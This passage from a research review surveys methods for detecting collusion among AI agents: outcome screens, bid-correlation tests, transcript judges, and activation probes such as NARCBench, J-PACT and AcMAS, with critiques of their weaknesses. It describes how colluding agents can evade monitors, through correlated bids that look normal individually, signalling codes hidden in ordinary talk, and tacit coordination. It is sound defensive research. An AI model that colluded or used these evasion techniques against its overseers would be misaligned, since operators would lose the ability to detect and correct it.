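| Instructions to the two agents | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise your joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

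Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first row as a sign of hidden collusion, which appears in actions but not in words. The counts alone don't support this. If the private channel had no effect, the advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and it would rise in 11 or more of 19 models about one time in three. The standards also differ between columns, since any rise in advantage counts but the judge's score has to rise by a full point. The second row is much stronger evidence, because 15 or more rises would occur by chance about one time in 100.

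The two measures often disagreed about individual models. Their correlation across models was −0.24 with normal instructions and −0.14 when the agents were told to collude. With 19 models, neither value differs reliably from zero, but there is no sign that a high score on one measure predicts a high score on the other. Some agents planned to collude in their messages and then chose actions that did not benefit them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A judge reading the messages would flag these agents even though a test of outcomes would clear them.

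An operator who checks only the group's total outcome can also miss collusion. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources could favour themselves without reducing the group's performance. When Nakamura and colleagues told these coalitions to keep the total reward unchanged, the coalitions usually had an advantage, but the group's regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

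Coalition advantage is hard to use in practice because the auditor must already know who is in the coalition. An auditor who instead searches for the pair with the largest advantage needs a higher threshold, as in subset scanning. The method also requires a formula for the rewards, which few real workplaces have. A private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more room to communicate, so an advantage may simply reflect better coordination. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

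### Prices and bids

Idowu and colleagues describe how authorities screen market outcomes for signs of collusion. Electricity regulators look for unusually uniform prices and for firms that withhold capacity together, while procurement authorities look for suspicious distributions of bids and for firms that take turns winning. Some of these screens still work when only a few of the bidders collude. Idowu and colleagues propose similar screens for AI agents but don't test them. They warn that agents with shared training data or similar models can behave alike without coordinating.

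Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured how large this effect is. They begin with a conspiracy that leaves every agent's own bids unchanged in distribution, an auction version of Ann and Ben's pact. Each bid contains a random part that public information can't explain. Colluding agents replace it with

√ρ z + √(1 − ρ) e,

where z is a random number common to the colluders, e is the agent's own random number, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum has the same distribution for every ρ between 0 and 1, but the correlation between two colluders is ρ. They can each calculate z from a shared secret key and the public details of the auction, so they need no messages during the auction.

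The conspiracy is profitable because the seller receives the highest bid. If two bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3. If the bids are always identical, it averages 1/2, so the seller loses a quarter of the revenue. If they move in opposite directions, it averages 3/4. Colluders in this model therefore do best by bidding alike, whereas the suspicious firms in the road contracts Bajari and Ye studied had negatively correlated bids.

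Tests of one agent's bids do no better than chance, however many bids the auditor collects. In simulations with two colluders among eight bidders, six such tests had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, while a test of pairs of agents on the same data detected the strongest coupling every time. This result requires a new z in every auction, because if z changes slowly, each agent's successive bids become correlated, and an auditor can detect that in a single agent's history.

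Xu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in agents that had no instructions to collude. They took 20 language models from 19 developers, gave each model three prompts, and had the resulting 60 agents bid in 200 simulated auctions at each of five settings. After they adjusted for everything the auditor could observe about each auction, bids by two agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078), compared with 0.0001 for agents on different models. When they adjusted for only two of the six observable features, the same-model correlation was 0.110, so about half of that apparent coordination came from the four omitted features.

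A correlation of 0.053 is small, but in the earlier example of 1,200 honest agents, a similar correlation led to about 180,000 false alarms because the centre assumed independence.

Correlations can be much stronger in real markets. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders over 24 days in Ethereum's auctions for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, a screen had to ignore correlations below a floor of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how they cleaned the data. Sampling error alone would have required a floor of only about 0.025. More data did not lower this floor, because it reflected real differences between pairs of bidders.

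These figures assume that the bidders were honest. If some were colluding, their correlations raised the floor and made similar collusion harder to detect, just as a large anomaly in the training data can mislead the subspace method. One operator may also lawfully bid under several names, which produces the same pattern as collusion. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to detect agreements. They traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators.

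### Messages that look ordinary and coordination without messages

Colluders seldom need to communicate much. In an auction with four suppliers, two bits are enough to name the next winner. Ghanem points out that colluders can send those bits through a convention about wording, timing or the order of queries, and that each bid can look normal. Someone who reads every message may therefore have all the evidence and still not recognise it. Rewriting the messages before delivery would not affect a convention about timing. It might destroy a code that depends on exact wording, but Ghanem cites earlier work in which hidden codes survived paraphrasing.

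Agents can also find partners for collusion in public. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), language-model agents recognised potential colluders from clues in ordinary discussions, sometimes without being instructed to signal. Monitors that could read the full conversation missed many of these exchanges. Messages provided even less evidence in one of Rose and colleagues' simulated environments, where the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

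A stricter monitor would catch more of these cases but would also flag more honest groups. Mohsin and Rahman include several difficult kinds of honest group in their tests. Some agents coordinate honestly in a private channel, and others receive instructions to collude and refuse. In other groups, an agent openly states a preference, or openly known high costs push everyone towards the option that colluders would have chosen. A false-alarm rate measured only on groups with nothing to discuss would be little guide to how often a monitor flags honest groups like these.

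Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode with the agents' communication altered or partly removed, to test whether the agents agree because of their messages or because of a common cause. If two agents agree just as often when they cannot exchange messages, their messages did not cause the agreement. They may be copies of one model, or they may be following a convention they settled earlier, and the replay cannot distinguish between the two. If they agree less often, their messages contributed to the agreement, but the communication may have been legitimate.

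Tacit coordination requires no messages. Suppose two pricing agents each keep their price high as long as the other did so in the previous round. Each might truthfully reason that a price cut would provoke a price war. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring the reasoning of language-model pricing agents cannot detect this kind of collusion. It cites earlier research in which simple learning programs arrived at high prices and punished deviations, and evidence that margins at German petrol stations rose after they adopted pricing software. Rose and colleagues' definition of collusion requires communication, so it would cover this behaviour only if the prices themselves served as messages. Buyers pay more in either case, and a regulator can detect the higher prices only with a reliable estimate of what competitive prices would have been.

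## Detecting collusion from AI models' internal activations

An agent that hides a signal in ordinary conversation still has to compute it. In a card game, for instance, it has to keep track of the cards and choose a remark to tell its partner what they are. A monitor that can read the model's activations may find traces of this computation even when the words look innocent. The monitor needs the activations of every agent in the group, so the method suits a company that runs all the agents.

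Most of the evidence comes from NARCBench, which Rose and colleagues built from simulated groups of four agents. In each collusion run, two agents receive secret instructions to work together towards a particular outcome, and they have a private channel that the monitor can't read. In the matching control run, all four receive honest instructions.

### Committees, pipelines and card games

NARCBench has three parts. *Core* supplies the training data and consists of 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, such as hiring, auditing and medical ethics. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. The medical criteria slightly favour a 45-year-old teacher, but the colluders have to argue for a 62-year-old retired executive because the hospital's largest donor has asked for it. The colluders first confer in private, then all four agents discuss the case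 for three rounds and make their recommendations. Rose and colleagues varied the names, motives and writing styles so that a detector could not rely on a recurring phrase, and made some honest agents argumentative so that it could not rely on forceful language.

*Transfer* tests whether a detector trained on committees works elsewhere. It has six scenarios for each of six other tasks:

- code review, where one agent submits code with a security flaw and a complicit reviewer raises only cosmetic points
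- a software release pipeline, where one agent writes flawed code and another writes tests that avoid the flaw
- stock recommendations, where one analyst praises a target stock and another criticises the alternatives
- a knowledge base, where one curator writes a biased entry and another approves it
- a research report, where one agent gathers evidence selectively and another writes it up
- news coverage, where two journalists gradually shift the slant of a story.

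*Stego* consists of 20 games of blackjack. One colluder counts the cards and signals through table talk whether the count favours the players, and the other bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code before the game. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant an unfavourable count, a question about the game meant a neutral one, and enthusiasm about the table's luck meant a favourable one.

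Agents do not always collude when told to, so Rose and colleagues checked that both colluders had taken part, and kept 36 of the 50 Core collusion runs and 30 of the 36 Transfer runs. In some of the 20 Stego games the bets did not follow the count, but they kept all 20 because the colluders were still attempting the scheme.

### The probe

The probe turns each agent's activations into one local score:

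1. Record the activation vector at the end of the agent's public message, in five layers near the middle of the model. In the model Qwen3-32B, each vector has 5,120 numbers. For Core, average the vectors over the three rounds of discussion. For Transfer and Stego, use only the final round.
2. Rescale each of the activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate colluders from honest agents in the Core collusion runs.
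4. Scale the classifier's weights to form a vector d of length 1. The score of a new agent with rescaled activations z is then s = z · d, which measures how far its activations lie in the direction typical of colluders.

The 36 collusion runs supply only 144 agents, half of them colluders. A probe with 5,120 inputs can easily overfit so few examples, so only its results on new agents are informative. Rose and colleagues train the probe on 16 of Core's 17 fields and test it on the remaining one, repeating this for each field. For Transfer and Stego, they train it on all of Core and apply it unchanged.

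More flexible classifiers did worse, as one would expect with so few examples. On Qwen3-32B, the logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.81 over Transfer and Stego, while a small neural network averaged 0.56.

It is unclear how far these test results influenced the probe's design. In an earlier version of the paper, Rose and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the classifier's settings by its AUROC on Transfer and Stego, which would make the results for Qwen3-32B somewhat too favourable. In the October revision, they describe choosing the settings by Core alone, but the settings and results are the same. They did not retune the settings for the other three models, so this problem affects those results less.

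### Five rules for the group

Rose and colleagues test five ways of turning the agents' activations or scores into one number for the group. The table shows which of the three approaches each one belongs to.

| Rule | What the monitor computes | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | It joins the four activation vectors in order of probe score, reduces them to 50 numbers by principal component analysis and applies a classifier | Centralised fusion |
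| Peak Suspicion | The highest score | Decision-level fusion |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two | Decision-level fusion |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier's verdict on the variance, range and mean of the scores and on the Deception Split | Decision-level fusion |
| Activation Alignment | The average cosine similarity of the six pairs of activation vectors | Correlation-based detection |

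Suppose a group with two colluders has scores of 2.0, 1.6, −0.4 and −0.8, and an honest group, working on a task that makes everybody look slightly suspicious, has scores of 1.9, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5. Peak Suspicion hardly distinguishes the groups (2.0 against 1.9), but Deception Split separates them clearly (2.4 against 0.3). The Asymmetry Probe also receives the means, 0.6 and 1.7, and learns from Core how much weight to give each quantity.

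Two of the methods fit their categories only loosely, because Sorted Concatenation is a hybrid and Activation Alignment measures similarity at one moment instead of correlation over time.

Activation Alignment can also miss collusion because opposite changes in similarity cancel out in the average. Two colluders and two honest agents form one colluding pair, one honest pair and four mixed pairs. If collusion raises the similarity of the colluding pair by 0.08 and lowers that of each mixed pair by 0.02, the average stays the same. A slightly larger rise would increase the average and slightly larger falls would reduce it, so it is unclear whether the monitor should treat a higher or a lower average as suspicious.

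### Results on four models

In the first version of the paper, the AUROC on Transfer was 0.64 for Sorted Concatenation, 0.81 for Peak Suspicion, 0.80 for Deception Split, 0.84 for the Asymmetry Probe and 0.54 for Activation Alignment. On Stego, the five rules scored between 0.90 and 1.00. On these figures, decision-level fusion did better on Transfer, and the approaches differed little on Stego.

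The revision covers four open-weight models. On Core, the best rules had an AUROC of 1.00 on every model. The next table gives the AUROC on Transfer, then on Stego.

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
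| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

The ranking of the rules changes from model to model. Deception Split is the best rule for Transfer on Qwen3-32B but the second worst on DeepSeek-R1-32B. Activation Alignment is the worst rule for Transfer on the first three models but the best on GPT-OSS-20B, where it is also the best for Stego.

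The Transfer average for GPT-OSS-20B covers only three of the six tasks, because in the other three the model refused every attempt at collusion or failed the audit. Activation Alignment leads mainly because of the release pipeline, where its AUROC was 0.98. In code review it scored only 0.57, while Peak Suspicion scored 0.80. The missing tasks don't explain why the methods rank differently on Qwen3-32B. On the same three tasks, Deception Split still averages 0.91 for that model and Activation Alignment averages 0.45.

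The Stego result is more reliable because it comes from 20 games of each kind. On GPT-OSS-20B, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that the direction the probe had learned from committees transferred poorly to a card game. Activation Alignment doesn't use the probe, so it can still work when the probe fails.

### Does each kind of collusion suit one approach?

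Rose and colleagues originally said the results were uneven because different kinds of collusion call for different approaches. Hidden signals, for example, should change how the colluders process a conversation that all the players read, and Activation Alignment is meant to detect that change.

The best approach to a given task varies between models, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation. On Stego, Activation Alignment is far ahead on GPT-OSS-20B but comes last on DeepSeek-R1-32B, with 0.76 against 1.00 for Sorted Concatenation. On the release pipeline, the best approach is Deception Split on Qwen3-32B, Sorted Concatenation on Llama-3.1-70B and Activation Alignment on the other two models.

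Much of the variation between Transfer tasks could be chance. On Qwen3-32B, the release pipeline had only four collusion runs that passed the audit and six honest runs. With so few runs, random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.75 or higher about one time in eight, and Deception Split's winning AUROC was 0.73.

Peak Suspicion uses only the highest of four local scores, yet it separates the Stego runs perfectly on two models and almost perfectly on a third. At least one colluder can therefore be recognised from its own activations, without comparing them with its partner's. A benchmark could show the particular value of correlation-based detection only if each colluder's activations looked normal on their own, as Ann's and Ben's records did.

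The numbers do support the weaker claim that none of the five rules is best everywhere. In the October revision, Rose and colleagues link this to the lack of a known uniformly most powerful test. That may be why, but a probe that transfers badly to some models would produce the same pattern.

### Strict thresholds and larger groups

On Llama-3.1-70B, where detection worked best, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 on Transfer. Its recall was only 0.38 at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and no other rule did better. This recall is consistent with the AUROC, since an AUROC of 0.92 implies a recall of about 0.37 at that false-alarm rate if the scores of honest and colluding groups are normally distributed with equal variance. On Stego, Activation Alignment detected every collusive game at the same nominal false-alarm rate.

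The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is nominal because Transfer has only 36 honest runs. A single false alarm among them is a rate of 2.8 per cent, so a detector can meet the 1 per cent limit only by raising none. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 8 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none. An operator would need about 300 honest runs without a false alarm to be equally confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Mohsin and Rahman also object that there are too few honest runs. When they reran the detectors on the activations that Rose and colleagues had released, the best AUROC on Transfer was between 0.79 and 0.85, and recall at the nominal 1 per cent false-alarm rate was between 17 and 23 per cent.

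Performance on Transfer also fell when Rose and colleagues doubled the group to eight Qwen3-32B agents, of which two, three or four colluded.

| Rule | 2 colluders | 3 colluders | 4 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Deception Split | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

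With two colluders, Peak Suspicion's AUROC drops from 0.84 in a group of four to 0.51 in a group of eight. Some loss is inevitable because each extra honest agent adds another chance of a high score. But under the Gaussian model from the section on combining scores, four extra honest agents would lower the AUROC only to about 0.78. The rest of the drop must have another cause. Perhaps the probe's scores mean something different in a longer conversation among more agents.

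Rose and colleagues suggest that Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe work best when the colluders are a clear minority, which would explain why both did worse with four colluders than with three. With samples of the original size, though, a difference of about 0.1 could easily be due to chance. On Stego, every rule had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for all three coalition sizes.

### Reading the table talk instead

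Rose and colleagues also gave the blackjack conversations to language models and asked them to judge each game. They varied which model they used, how much they told it about card counting, and the examples they gave it.

| Judge | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told and given card-counting examples | 2 | 0 |
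| Qwen3-32B, given Core examples | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told and given card-counting examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given Core examples | 11 | 0 |

The probes learned from Core, so the fairest comparison is with a judge that has also seen examples from Core. Given such examples, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 55 per cent of the collusive games with no false alarms. If we treat its yes-or-no verdict as a score, its AUROC is about 0.78, well below the 0.99 or 1.00 of the best activation rule on each model.

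In Rose and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 11 of the 40 games from their transcripts, and all 11 were collusive. Flagging 11 games at random would do this only about one time in 14,000. This conflicts with their claim that transcript judges, including stronger Claude models, can't separate these games without examples of the signalling itself.

A casino might look for collusion without reading the conversation, by comparing the bets with the cards. The correlation between a player's bets and the card count averaged +0.42 for the colluder who placed the large bets, and was close to zero for everybody else. But each game has only seven hands, so a player who ignores the count would still have a correlation above 0.67 by chance about 5 per cent of the time, if bets are roughly Gaussian. This colluder's correlation exceeded that level in 10 of the 20 games. The check would need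 longer games to match the probes, and it would also flag an honest player who counted cards without a partner.

### Running all three approaches at once

Since no approach was best everywhere, Rose and colleagues advised in April that a monitor should run all three and raise an alarm if any of them does. This applies the OR rule from decision-level fusion to tests instead of nodes, and it has the same weakness, which is that a single test's false alarm makes the whole monitor raise a false alarm.

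Three tests that each have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can have a combined rate of up to 3 per cent. The combined rate is 2.97 per cent if their errors are independent, and 1 per cent if they always raise false alarms together. To be sure of staying at 1 per cent overall, the operator has to run each test at a third of 1 per cent. If the scores are Gaussian, this lowers the recall of a test that detected 50 per cent of cases at the original threshold to about 35 per cent.

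Whether the combination is worth this loss depends on how much the tests' misses overlap. If three such tests miss cases independently, at least one catches about 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single test at 1 per cent. If they all catch the same cases, the combination catches only 35 per cent, and the single test is better. The rules in NARCBench are not independent, because Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe all use the same four scores, and Sorted Concatenation uses them to order its vectors. Activation Alignment is more separate, but its AUROC on Qwen3-32B's Transfer runs was 0.48, so it would mainly have added false alarms.

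A better procedure accounts for the overlap between tests by setting one threshold from the most extreme result in each honest group, as in subset scanning. An overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 honest groups with this method, compared with at least 299 if each test has its own threshold set at a third of 1 per cent. Core has 50 honest groups, and honest groups on a new kind of task may have different scores.

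### J-PACT and the concepts a pair shares

The probe needs labelled examples of collusion, which an operator has only for schemes that somebody anticipated. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) propose a method that needs no labels, the Jacobian Pair Contrast (J-PACT). It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group.

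J-PACT finds an agent's concepts using the Jacobian lens, a technique that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. The last step of a language model turns its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying that step directly to an earlier layer can give misleading results, because the earlier layer may represent information differently. The Jacobian lens translates between the two layers using the average effect, over many prompts, that a small change in the earlier layer would have on the final layer. Each token then has its own direction in the earlier layer. The monitor approximates an agent's activations as a weighted sum of at most 25 of these directions, which gives a short list of words that the model is disposed to say at that point, whether or not it says them.

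Molinari and Bettineschi first checked which words the colluders' lists contained, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders in Core had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their leading words, compared with 33 when the same agents received honest instructions. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those that were unusually common among these same colluders.

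A card-counting experiment gives stronger evidence that the models use these concepts. The researchers swapped the "hot" and "negative" components in the receiving colluder's activations at every position except the one where it gives its answer. The model then classified 57 per cent of the unfavourable counts as favourable, up from 2 per cent. Swapping the components for random pairs of words had no such effect.

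To compare agents, J-PACT divides the weight a of each concept c by the total weight on that agent's list:

z_{i,c} = a_{i,c} / (sum of agent i's weights)

The strength with which agents i and j share the concept is the geometric mean of their two shares:

g_{ij,c} = √(z_{i,c} × z_{j,c})

It then subtracts the average strength with which either of them shares the concept with an outsider k, in a group of N agents:

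r_{ij,c} = max(0, g_{ij,c} − (sum over outsiders of (g_{ik,c} + g_{jk,c})) / (2(N − 2)))

Suppose "conceal" has 16 per cent of the weight on A's list, 4 per cent on B's and none on C's or D's. A and B share it with strength √(0.16 × 0.04) = 0.08, and neither shares it with an outsider, so the contrast is 0.08. If "patient" has 10 per cent of the weight on all four lists, every pair shares it with strength 0.10, so the contrast is 0. To score a pair, J-PACT averages each concept's contrasts over layers and rounds, then averages the results over all the concepts that the pair shared more with each other than with outsiders in at least one layer and round. The group's score is the highest score among its pairs.

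The subtraction accounts for the common causes that make honest agents alike. All four agents have read the same messages, so concepts the task puts on every list cancel out. The group itself provides the normal level, but the operator still needs honest groups to set the alarm threshold. J-PACT could also reduce communication. If each agent's server computed its own list, it could send 25 words and their weights in about 100 bytes per layer, instead of 10 kilobytes for a vector of 5,120 activations.

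### How well J-PACT works

Molinari and Bettineschi compared J-PACT with the NARCBench probes and with a simple word list, which scores each pair of agents by how strongly their activations point towards 18 words such as "secretly", "scheme" and "decode". The table gives the average AUROC over four models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Detector | Core | Transfer | Stego |
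|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probes | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| Word list | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

On Core, J-PACT uses no labels, yet it comes fairly close to the probes and clearly beats the word list. The probe figures average the five group rules, so an operator who knew the best rule could expect a somewhat larger gap between the probes and J-PACT. The models read transcripts that NARCBench had already released instead of playing the agents themselves, which makes the detectors easier to compare but is less like live monitoring.

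The Stego result is weaker evidence about J-PACT than it seems, because the word list separated the games perfectly on all four models without testing for anything that a pair shares exclusively. As with Peak Suspicion, the colluders are easy to recognise individually.

J-PACT performs better with more rounds. On Core, the average AUROC rises from 0.781 with one round to 0.903 with two and 0.921 with three. On Stego, it rises from 0.879 with one round to 0.948 with two and 0.991 with seven. Concepts that two honest agents share by chance tend to change from round to round, so averaging across rounds reduces their influence.

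When J-PACT raises an alarm among four agents, it can divide them into two pairs, but an investigator still has to work out which pair colluded. J-PACT subtracts the same average, that of the four mixed pairs, whether it scores A and B or C and D. Two honest agents may also score higher than the colluders because they share a concept that the colluders lack, such as fairness. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the highest-scoring pair was either the colluding pair or the two honest agents in 99 per cent of the Core runs that J-PACT detected and in all the Stego runs, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

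J-PACT does no better than guessing on Transfer. This may be partly because it has only one observation of each agent there, but a single round was enough for 0.781 on Core. The larger problem is probably that J-PACT assumes all honest agents have the same role. In a release pipeline, the code writer and the test writer deal with the program's functions, while the deployer decides whether to release it. Two honest agents with related jobs will share concepts that the others lack, and J-PACT can't distinguish this from collusion. Molinari and Bettineschi regard the same-role assumption as a basic feature of the method. The agents must also run on the same model, because activations from different models have no common coordinates.

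Larger coalitions weaken the contrast because some of the agents outside any given pair are also colluding. Suppose three of four agents each give 10 per cent of their weight to a concept that the fourth lacks. Any two of the three share it with strength 0.10, but their average with the other two agents is 0.05. The contrast is therefore 0.05, half what it would be if only two agents colluded. In a group of eight, the same trio would have a contrast of 0.083. If every agent in the group colludes to the same degree, the contrast disappears.

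## Whether the activation detectors detect collusion itself

In every NARCBench collusion run, the colluders had secret instructions to collude and the honest agents did not. A probe that detected only these instructions would separate the two groups perfectly, whatever the agents decided to do. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman argued that the published monitors mostly work this way.

Rose and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They put the instruction only in the colluders' system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), never in the message that asks for a public reply. But the model processes its system prompt before it writes, so the instruction can affect its activations. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. Neither half had a secret instruction, though, so this check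 can't show whether the main probe responds to one. Agents that received the instruction but did not follow it would have been the most informative cases, but Rose and colleagues discarded those runs when they checked that the colluders had taken part.

Monitors for single models have a similar weakness. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent reads, such as an email. In the usual test, a simple classifier using only position in the conversation and text length had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes flagged a median of 80 per cent of matching conversations without the injection, and 98 per cent of harmless notices in the same format. Adding such cases to the training data as negative examples reduced these figures to 17 and 11 per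 cent.

### Agents who receive the instruction and refuse

Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark has 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes. (The types of committee episode they list add up to 4,300, so the 2,500 figure evidently leaves some out.) The committees discuss the 50 scenarios from NARCBench's Core, but they have three to eight members. Anywhere from one member to all but one may receive secret instructions. The members, all played by Qwen3-14B, talk for four rounds and then vote. In the code reviews, a board decides whether to accept a change with a hidden flaw, and the colluders try to get it approved.

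The benchmark's main innovation is a group of refusers, agents that receive the same instruction and private-channel invitation as the colluders, word for word, plus a sentence telling them that they have decided not to take part. A monitor that detects collusion should score colluders higher than refusers. Other agents, the free choosers, receive the same instruction with a sentence leaving the decision to them; 1,802 joined the scheme and 560 refused. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five versions and tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising phrases.

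### Detecting the vote

Mohsin and Rahman count collusion as successful if every colluder votes for the option they were meant to promote. After the vote, a rule that flags an episode whenever anybody votes for that option detects successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990. The rule uses neither the activations nor the discussion, and it can't detect anything before the vote. Two language models that judged the conversations also did much worse before the vote (AUROC 0.67) than after it (0.97). For their other tests, Mohsin and Rahman therefore score each episode before the vote and include failed attempts.

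They write that NARCBench's Core has the same flaw, but this is less clear. Rose and colleagues describe taking the Core activations from the three rounds of discussion, before the final recommendations, but in one appendix they place the recording at the final stage. They did select their collusion runs by outcome, keeping only those in which both colluders voted for the target.

### Detecting the instruction

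Mohsin and Rahman trained one probe using NARCBench's published recipe, which compares colluders with the honest members of the same committees. The negative examples for their strongest probe also included refusers, honest coordinators and other innocent agents. The table shows how well several detectors separated 1,000 attempts at collusion from 1,900 innocent episodes before the vote.

| Detector | Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | AUROC |
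|---|---|---|
| Published recipe | 6% | 0.78 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% | 0.68 |
| Better of the two language-model judges | 25% | 0.67 |
| Strongest probe | 86% | 0.99 |

The published recipe could not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The strongest probe separated them perfectly, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence, so the probe might have detected that sentence instead of the decision to collude or refuse. Mohsin and Rahman therefore deleted the instruction and the private messages, ran the same public messages through the model and recorded new activations. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

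The drop was smaller elsewhere. Without the instruction, the AUROC was 0.75 in code review, 0.77 for committees played by Qwen3-32B and 0.80 for those played by Mistral-Small-24B. Only code review met Mohsin and Rahman's preset criterion for a full replication.

When the model processes a colluder's message without the instruction, it can represent a secret goal or decision only so far as the message reveals it. So the fall to 0.61 shows that the probe depends on the private text, but not whether the probe had been responding to the instruction or to a decision the model made because of it.

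Two other tests keep the instruction and compare agents who behaved differently. In the first, the strongest probe flagged 59 per cent of collusion episodes in which the colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. It flagged 90 per cent of episodes in which the colluders acted and 5 per cent of episodes with agents who refused. In the second test, among agents free to choose, the probe ranked those who joined above those who refused, with an AUROC of 0.86.

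Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the free choosers' scores depend mostly on the prompt, but their averages suggest a more even split between the prompt and the decision to join. Agents who refused scored 2.17 standard deviations above ordinary messages, and agents who joined after the same prompt scored 4.92. Joining is therefore associated with a further rise of 2.75, though some of that may come from what the joiners wrote.

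Distinguishing colluders from ordinary agents, the usual test, is also easy without activations. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size did this with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers was 0.54.

### AcMAS and departures from normal activations

AcMAS, which Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) present in *When Agents Go Rogue*, needs no examples of collusion to define its score. It works as follows:

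1. Record the final-layer activations of agents during normal work, scale each vector to length 1 and average them into a prototype.
2. Compute how far a new agent's activations point away from the prototype, using 1 minus a cosine similarity.
3. Flag the agent if this distance exceeds a threshold.

AcMAS turns each agent's activations into a local score and a verdict, as in decision-level fusion, but it doesn't combine the verdicts. Xu and colleagues report that the activations of compromised agents are closer to one another than to those of normal agents. A correlation-based detector could use this pattern, but AcMAS scores each agent separately.

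In tests, AcMAS had an F1 score of 0.94 when the agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they worked at their own pace. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Detectors based on graphs of the agents' messages scored 0.72 and 0.38. The attacks came from malicious prompts or messages, so a compromised agent had usually received text that normal agents had not.

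The detector's code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it and applied it to their committees. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders, 85 per cent of refusers, 76 per cent of honest coordinators and 19 per cent of ordinary agents. An operator who wants to know which agents an attacker has contacted might accept alarms about refusers. Alarms about honest coordinators are harder to defend, because these agents had received only a harmless private instruction to examine the evidence carefully.

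### Attempts that leave little public evidence

In 57 per cent of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. (The figure for code review was 52 per cent.) Most of these attempts failed. Based on Mohsin and Rahman's figures, only about one in seven ended with every colluder voting for the target.

One test of how much a text monitor could detect used a language model to label the option that each message supported. The labels matched the majority view of three people on 97 per cent of a sample of 60 messages. A classifier then received every member's public position in every round. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 5 per cent of collusion attempts, while the strongest probe caught 86 per cent. Among the attempts without public advocacy, the classifier caught none and the probe caught 77 per cent.

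Text monitors can catch more than the 5 per cent that Mohsin and Rahman treat as their upper bound. From the same discussions, the word-count classifier caught 20 per cent and one of the language-model judges caught 25 per cent. Besides the positions expressed in a message, its wording or tone may provide clues. The comparison still supports their main point that the probe outperforms text monitors largely because activations reflect private instructions, which somebody reading the public discussion doesn't have.

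### Signs of a decision or a goal

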